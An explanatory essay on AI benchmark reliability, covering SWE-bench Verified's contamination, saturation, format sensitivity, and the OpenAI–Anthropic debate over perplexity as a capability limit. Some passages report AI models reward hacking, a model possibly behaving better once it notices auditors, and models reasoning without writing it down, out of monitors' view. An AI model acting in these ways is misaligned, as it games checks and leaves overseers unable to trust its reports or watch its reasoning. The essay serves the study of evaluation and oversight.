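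SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The system edits the code, and automatic tests check whether the problem is fixed. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after people checked the tasks, and companies regularly quoted scores on it when they launched models. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the unsolved tasks were too hard or broken.

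OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model GPT-5.2 kept failing and found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty tests, which could reject working code. In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required function names that weren't in the instructions, and in 18.8 percent they checked for features that weren't in the instructions either. The faulty tasks come to about 82, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A programmer who failed those 82 and solved the rest would score about 84 percent, only three points above the best system.

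The audit also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini could reproduce the original programmers' exact fixes. The faulty tests help expose this kind of leak, because a model that uses the right function name without being told it has probably seen the solution. A tester could therefore plant a few impossible tasks and watch for systems that pass them.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Models that had scored about 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified scored about 23 percent on Pro. Contamination doesn't account for the whole drop, because Pro uses different software projects and its tasks may be harder. To measure the effect of contamination alone, a tester would need equally difficult tasks from before and after a model's training data ends. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

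### Saturation

A test is saturated when systems score so near the top that its scores no longer distinguish them. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, became saturated in about five years. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4 percent, not much better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, GPT-4 86.4 percent, GPT-4o 88.7 percent and, in 2025, GPT-4.1 90.2 percent. Companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores.

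About 6.5 percent of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a system that knew everything would score only about 93 percent. A higher score would be suspicious, because the system would have to match some of the answer key's mistakes. The usual sign of saturation is that scores bunch together near the top while the gaps between the same systems keep growing on harder work.

When a new test replaces a saturated one, its scores don't continue the old trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR's time horizon avoids this problem because a single scale covers models from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

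### Wording and format

A trustworthy score should stay about the same when a test's format changes in ways that wouldn't affect a person who knew the answers. Anthropic reported in 2023 that relabelling MMLU's options from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could change a model's accuracy by about 5 percent. That is roughly the size of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, so formatting alone could change the apparent gap between those two models.

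Evaluators should ask each question in several forms and report the spread of scores. If two systems swap ranks when the format changes, the test hasn't shown which is better. Evaluators should also vary the software around the model and report that spread, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show.

### Prediction outside the test

A test of general ability should predict how well a system does on other tasks. Reading comprehension tests failed this check. Second Thoughts points out that by 2018 language models were beating people on one such benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. ADeLe did better because its ability levels helped to predict answers on unseen benchmarks, but those benchmarks also had answer keys.

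In a passage that Ftrain quotes, Anthropic compared METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. The longest one in a thousand uninterrupted stretches of work there lasted about 42 minutes. METR's figure is the time a person would need, not the time the model runs, so the gap doesn't mean that the score failed to predict real use. Users also interrupt Claude Code, and it stops to ask them questions. A fair check would be to give the model a sample of users' own jobs, record how long each takes a person, and see whether the model succeeds as often as its score implies.

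A tester should also check whether the score predicts better than the model's release date does. Benchmark scores rise over time, and this trend, which Krakauer had to remove, can make any two measures look related.

### When a score becomes a target

A test can pass all these checks and still stop measuring ability well once people care about the result. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Scores normally track ability because improving the ability is the main way to raise the score. Once money or prestige depends on the score, people look for easier ways to raise it.

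In 2013 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that passing the Turing test is much weaker evidence of intelligence if a program was designed to pass it. If an AI built to track rats through a city passed a Turing test given on a whim, that would be strong evidence, because nobody had prepared it for the test. Armstrong therefore advised testers to vary their tests, keep them secret and change the conditions without warning. They might, for instance, ask a chatbot to do calculus or a calculus program to write music.

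The advice has proved sound, since programs won at Loebner contests with the help of typing errors, and solutions to SWE-bench Verified leaked. People would fail some of these surprises too, so a tester should give people the same ones. A machine is narrow if it fails nearly everything it wasn't built for, but not if it fails one odd task, as a person might.

Keeping questions secret, however, prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. OpenAI could find the broken tests in SWE-bench Verified because it could read them. Burnell and colleagues' proposal to have an independent party audit private tasks is probably the best compromise.

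Models can also learn reward hacking, which means passing a check without doing the task. They often learn it in training, which rewards them for passing checks. The AI security company Gray Swan measured how often models reward-hacked in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a rate of 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of any model, and 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Several other companies' models had double-digit rates. Anyone using scores from an automatic marker should therefore inspect a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

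### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise over time, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of "model IQ", and on other evaluations.

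Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester takes text that the model hasn't seen and records the probability it gives to each word that actually comes next. (Models really predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) If there are *N* words and the model gave the *i*th one a probability of *pᵢ*, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

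A model that gives each correct next word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, equivalent to choosing between four equally likely words. A model that alternates between 1/2 and 1/8 also has a perplexity of 4, because the formula averages logarithms. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

Companies usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, or loss. A perplexity of 4 is a loss of about 1.39. Lower is better on both scales.

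Predicting text and compressing it take the same skill. A program can store a word to which the model gave probability *p* in about log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a word with probability 1/4 takes two bits and a word with probability 1/2 takes one. Better predictions make the file smaller, and anyone with the same model can unpack it. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a passage to estimate how far English could be compressed. In 2006 Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, launched a prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia, on the view that compressing human knowledge well requires intelligence. This is plausible because text contains almost every kind of problem, including arithmetic, which a model has to do to predict what follows "34957 plus 70764 is".

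Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for perplexity on November 22 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Each big improvement in prediction, he argues, has brought abilities that nobody had trained for directly. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could converse fluently. GPT-4, at 0.91, could reason step by step. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, and wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they can monitor such models better.

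Perplexity does well on two of the checks. It has stayed useful from GPT-2 to the present, while most benchmarks saturated within a few years. Developers can also calculate it before the later stages of training, so they could use it as an early warning. But text can't be predicted perfectly, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. As models approach that minimum, Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to correspond to larger gains in intelligence, which would make it hard to decide where to set the next limit.

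It does less well on format, because the result depends on the test text and on how a company divides text into tokens. OpenAI's published figures are for predicting its own internal computer code, which Pachocki admits is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Microsoft could report a comparable figure, 0.819 for its model MAI-2 Base, only because it uses OpenAI's tokens and OpenAI gave it access to the test text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Microsoft's suggestion that companies might report bits per byte of text instead, which would remove the dependence on tokens, though companies would still need to use the same test text.

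Its record as a predictor is mixed. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. He also quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit of 0.70 would therefore mark a point where something new may happen, but we would not know what.

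### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, published the company's loss figures, praised OpenAI for sharing its data, and argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first drawback is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results. It can become much more capable without any change in its loss.

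To show this, Kaplan used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index combines many benchmarks into one score using item response theory, a statistical method that places test-takers and questions on the same scale. A model can get a score without being tested on every benchmark.

| Model | Loss, on its maker's own data | Score on Anthropic's index |
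|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so Claude's lower figures don't mean that Claude predicts better. Even among OpenAI's own models, a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper one.

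METR's analysis of November 24 supports the same conclusion. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the dispute, reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen about 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026, while the capability index has not sped up by nearly as much. So a given drop in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in capability.

This argument defeats a limit based on loss alone, but OpenAI hadn't proposed one. Pachocki had listed advances outside pretraining among perplexity's weaknesses and had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". The companies disagree about how much weight to give to loss.

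Kaplan's second drawback is Goodhart's law in reverse. Developers are tempted to inflate a benchmark score, but to worsen a score that is subject to a limit. A developer could change how it ends a training run, add another training objective, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. Each would make the loss look worse without weakening the finished product. Customers don't choose products by their loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing, whereas looking weak on a capability index would require selling a worse product or lying.

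That is a good argument for models on sale, but a weaker one for models that a company uses only internally, because the company could test them with poor settings and no customer would notice. Kaplan would address this by having outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of the staff, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to allow.

The third drawback concerns safety. If a limit covered only pretraining, companies might train smaller models and make up the difference with more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a mistake in the rewards can teach a model to chase scores. In automated audits of four Claude models, misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained model grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan rightly calls this preliminary, since it covers only four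 models. Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for the auditors.

OpenAI has the opposite worry. Companies monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, and OpenAI found that models with a lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan accepts this, but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve too. Neither company has shown which danger is greater.

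Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measurements: a capability index measured after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan would also have companies wait some days before using a new internal model for that research. The index would need the checks described here, because any contamination or saturation in its benchmarks would distort it. Early reactions were sympathetic to both sides. The AI researcher Elvis Saravia welcomed the figures and added that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning.

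Limits need not depend on the model's score. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict the computing power that companies spend on improving AI. They ask that any definition of capabilities activities meet three conditions: obeying the limit must slow progress, companies must not be able to escape it by relabelling their work, and reasonable experts must largely agree on what counts. Loss alone fails the second condition if Kaplan is right that a company could easily inflate it.

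### Definitions in laws and contracts

A measure written into law can go out of date even if no one games it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training, according to 机器之心. On the day of Kaplan's reply, another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms had made computing power a worse guide to ability. Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold ten times lower.

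The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, would also outlaw systems that have certain "precursor" traits. Listing traits avoids combining everything into one number, but a regulator would need a test for each trait, and a company facing a ban would have a strong incentive to make the trait hard to detect.

Aguilera Briones observes that whoever sets the working definition of AGI also decides when anyone can say it has arrived. For example, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, originally had rights to OpenAI's technology that excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached it. In 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial definition, under which AGI meant systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profits are easier to check than intelligence, but a narrow product with enough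 customers could meet that definition.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. An amendment in April 2026 removed that condition, so OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, whatever progress its technology makes.
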